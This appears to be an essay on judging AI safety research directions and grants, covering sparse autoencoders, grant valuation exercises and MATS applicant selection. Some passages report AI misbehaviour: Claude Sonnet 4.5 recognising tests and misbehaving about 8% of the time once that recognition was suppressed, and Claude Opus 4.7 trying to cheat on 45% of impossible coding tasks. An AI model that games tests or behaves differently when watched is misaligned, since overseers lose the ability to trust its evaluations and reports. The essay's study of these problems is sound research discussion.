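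Smith and colleagues said they wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone, but other groups were finding similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that detectors built from these patterns performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, researchers say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison. About a year and a half after Anthropic's paper, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a low priority.

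#### Later evidence

It still isn't clear how good the original bet was. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving altogether, but it had mostly become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They suppressed it by adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction they found from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that simpler tools work better once researchers know what they want to find.

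In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), research fellows still call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a newer method with a similar basic design. Both methods convert a model's activity into a readable form and then reconstruct the activity from it, but the newer one uses ordinary text instead of a dictionary of patterns. One of its lead developers, Subhash Kantamneni, had earlier worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. If the work on sparse autoencoders made the newer method possible, a funder who declared that work a failure in March 2025 was too hasty.

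*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) questioned the premise behind sparse autoencoders. Cammarata helped discover the early examples of superposition, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread them. In a preliminary check of one modern language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job (counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately). In 2023, Anthropic's researchers had found that the typical neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric for interpretability. The two results come from different models and tools, and Cammarata calls his idea a working hypothesis. If it is right, sparse autoencoders were mostly solving a problem that networks don't have.

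After the disappointment, the DeepMind team moved away from trying to understand networks fully. Cammarata draws nearly the opposite lesson and thinks this goal is closer than people believed, but that researchers chose the wrong tool. So even after several years of work by hundreds of researchers, the field has clear feedback about one method but not about the broader research direction.

Anthropic changed its priorities in December 2026, and the reasons Lindsey gave, such as models' unwritten reasoning, were largely about changes in AI systems and in what the company needed. Such changes can make a research direction more or less valuable regardless of how well anyone judged it at the start.

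#### Would a rubric have done better?

A rubric would probably have approved sparse autoencoders in early 2024, because the same researchers would have supplied the scores, and they thought success would help with nearly everything. The steadily improving numbers would also have looked like evidence of tractability. The neglectedness score would have fallen as more researchers joined the field, so a funder who rescored the direction every six months might have moved money elsewhere sooner. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked the analysis of features and circuits only 60th, but it came out two months after DeepMind's negative results.

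A few experts did have doubts. One commenter on Smith's post, who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems years earlier, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". That may have been good judgment, but a funder would need to see the commenter's other predictions to know. If 20 critics each doubt a different direction and half of the directions disappoint, ten critics will seem to have good judgment, even if they all chose at random.

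The most useful addition would have been for a funder to ask at the start which task the method should do better than simpler tools, and by when. Linear probes were already available for comparison, and Nanda's team believes it would have made much faster progress by measuring itself on such tasks. The comparison would have taken little work. If two people need three months for it, that is half a person-year. If ten people would otherwise spend another year on the method, the comparison saves more work on average than it takes, as long as it has more than a 5% chance of saving that year's work.

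### Valuing grants four years later

Funders could also wait a few years and ask well-informed people what each grant achieved. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried this with six researchers and nine grants. If their answers were reliable, funders could use them as an outcome measure for checking old scores.

Each researcher estimated how much more valuable one grant was than another, giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. In an app, they compared grants in pairs. On a separate form, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, a researcher's app and form ranges for the same grant didn't overlap, as if someone had said "10 to 100" and then "500 to 1,000".

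About a month later, the group talked for an hour and gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. For one grant, all six people's ranges included the values from 48 to 54. But wide ranges overlap easily. One person's ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and another's started at −16, meaning that person thought the grant might have done harm. The comparison with the earlier estimates is also imperfect, because one researcher only read notes from the discussion and another had used only one of the two methods.

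Sempere considers the agreement a weak sign of accuracy, because people may have shared real knowledge or just followed the group. A second group could test this by making its own estimates, since agreement within each staged NIH panel didn't carry over to the others.

An earlier exercise had similar problems. In the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers compared 15 pieces of writing, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They ranked the works in roughly the same order but disagreed about the size of the gaps. One rated the best work about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, and another rated it several trillion times as valuable. One researcher's other answers implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared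 the two directly.

A ranking may be enough for a funder who only has to pick the best of three directions, but a funder practising hits-based giving also needs to know how much the directions differ in value.

An unreliable outcome measure slows learning. Suppose a funder's scores correlate 0.3 with the true value of grants, and the later valuations have a reliability of 0.25. The funder will see a correlation of only 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25) and will need results from about 350 grants to detect it, compared with 85 if the valuations were perfect. Sempere's exercise took roughly three to five hours per grant, so valuing 350 grants would take roughly 1,000 to 1,750 hours. A large foundation could pay for that work, but it might take years to make so many comparable grants.

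For weighty decisions, Sempere prefers to spell out how a grant might reduce risk and to estimate each step. One example concerns a research group that later became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sempere guessed a 12% chance that AI would match human abilities before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be responsible if it did. The group's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The total reduction in risk is

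0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16%

although Sempere's own figure is half that, apparently because of a slip. Writing out the steps makes this sort of mistake easy to find. It doesn't make the last step any easier to estimate, and Sempere thought that the true improvement could be less than 0.5 percentage points or more than 5.

### Predicting which applicants mentors choose

The research training programme MATS could compare a formula with a test of research taste, because it had hundreds of applicants and a result within weeks. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. AI models scored applicants for experimental projects against rubrics, and a formula combined the scores:

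total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Many mentors also asked their applicants to take the taste test, in which they evaluated an invented research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares both scores with the mentors' decisions on 393 people who took the test. Mentors put 103 of them on their ranked lists.

The analysis uses AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they left out. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The taste test had an AUC of 0.634 and the formula 0.624, each with a margin of error of about 0.07. Both predicted mentors' choices slightly better than chance, and neither was clearly better than the other.

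The rubric and taste-test scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so a programme that uses both should do better than one that chooses between them. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best combination would have an AUC of about 0.68.

The taste test may also be better than its AUC suggests, because the data still include 24 people whom MATS had caught misusing AI tools. They scored as high on average as the top group, but mentors ranked only three of them. Among the other test-takers, mentors ranked 47% of those whose work exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose work fell below expectations.

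All of this concerns mentors' opinions before the programme began. Nobody yet knows whether the people they ranked did better research. An AUC of 0.63 is close to what structured interviews achieve in hiring, but the interview studies measured later job performance. The mentors also seem to have seen the taste scores when they made their lists, so the test may have influenced the result it was meant to predict.

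MATS could ask how its fellows' projects turned out. But it would have results only for the applicants it admitted, so it would face the same restriction of range as the studies of NIH grants.

### What missing outcomes cost each method

Without data on outcomes, nobody can fit a rubric's weights to predict them. MATS could instead choose new weights that better predict its mentors' rankings, but the formula would then reproduce the mentors' mistakes along with their insights. Dawes showed that equal weights avoid the need for fitting, but they work only if higher scores on each criterion predict better outcomes.

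The criteria also go unchecked. A sensible-looking rubric might give points for "steady, measurable progress". Sparse autoencoders would have earned those points throughout 2024, but that progress turned out to be a poor indication of whether the method was useful. A funder can discover such a flaw only by comparing the criteria with results.

Kahneman and Klein recognised that formulas also have requirements, including a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that change slowly. Alignment research mostly lacks all three. Kahneman and Klein expected formulas to beat experts when outcomes are hard to predict but can be observed, because formulas pick up weak signals and use them consistently. Without observed outcomes, a funder can't tell which weak signals are predictive, so a rubric is still consistent but loses much of its other advantage over experts.

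Intuition has a different problem, because people keep learning from whatever feedback they get. Within a few years, a researcher learns to recognise the kinds of ideas that bring citations, job offers and invitations. This may look and feel like research taste. The learning is useful if popular ideas are also the ones that reduce risk. Otherwise, a longer career makes the researcher more confident without improving their choices.

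Senior researchers are probably skilled at the parts of the job where results come back quickly. They can often tell whether an experiment will be informative, how long it will take and whether a team can carry it out. That is a good reason to ask them to score feasibility, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much interpretability matters compared with debate.

### Whether intermediate results are good enough

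Scientists can't wait for final outcomes, and Nanda's team argues that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check. The team recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, a test they can run on today's models that stands in for the real goal. A proxy task is good only if success at it would really convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

Funders can use intermediate results in the same way, but the links in the chain matter. Coefficient Giving's staff made forecasts that correlated about 0.38 with short-term milestones. Suppose that milestones correlate 0.3 with reduced risk, and that the forecasts contain no other information about risk. The forecasts would then correlate with reduced risk at

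0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

The funder can measure the 0.38 within a few years, but the 0.3 is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. If the real figure were zero, better forecasts of milestones would have no value.

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI explain why the missing figure is so hard to find. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and they include dividing resources between research directions among these. Their paper is about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but they expect people to make mistakes on these tasks too.

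Conclusive feedback would come from observing whether a deployed system does something its developers didn't intend, but developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm just to find out. So researchers test weaker models, or models deliberately trained to misbehave, and somebody has to judge how well the results apply to the system they are worried about. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores are an example of how this can go wrong.

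Several successes may also provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a direction has produced ten encouraging papers, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is one in five. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this in safety assessments, and it applies equally to a funder reviewing a portfolio. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders shared the assumption of superposition, which Cammarata now disputes.

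In most sciences, repeated attempts eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who believed light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment research, the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

That is a good argument against relying on encouraging results, but a weaker one against relying on discouraging results. Suppose half of all directions would help with future systems, and 90% of those pass a test on current models, as do 50% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a direction is useful from 50% to 64%, while a failure lowers it to 17%. This is why DeepMind's comparison with linear probes was informative. A method that can't beat a simple tool on an ordinary task probably isn't ready for a much harder one.

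Failures can also be misleading, especially for ideas that need time or better models. Another commenter on Smith's post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that could pay off within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such tests, but thinks too many already do. It also uses its two-week limit to decide whether to continue, and allows longer for slow kinds of research. A funder could similarly wait three years before first reviewing work on theoretical guarantees and six months for an interpretability tool.

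Intermediate results may become harder to trust as AI agents do more of the research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can check carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Those attempts are fairly easy to catch, but a flawed argument about which research direction matters would be much harder.

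Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on finished research whose results the agents haven't seen. Funders could train people the same way. A new grantmaker could read 100 old proposals without names or dates, predict whether each method would beat a simple alternative, and see the answer straight away. At half an hour per proposal, this would take 50 hours, about a week's work, and provide more feedback than most grantmakers get in years. Experienced researchers would be harder to test because they already know the results of many of the projects. The exercise could teach people to spot weak experiments and to be less sure of themselves, but it couldn't teach them which directions reduce risk, because that isn't known for the old proposals.
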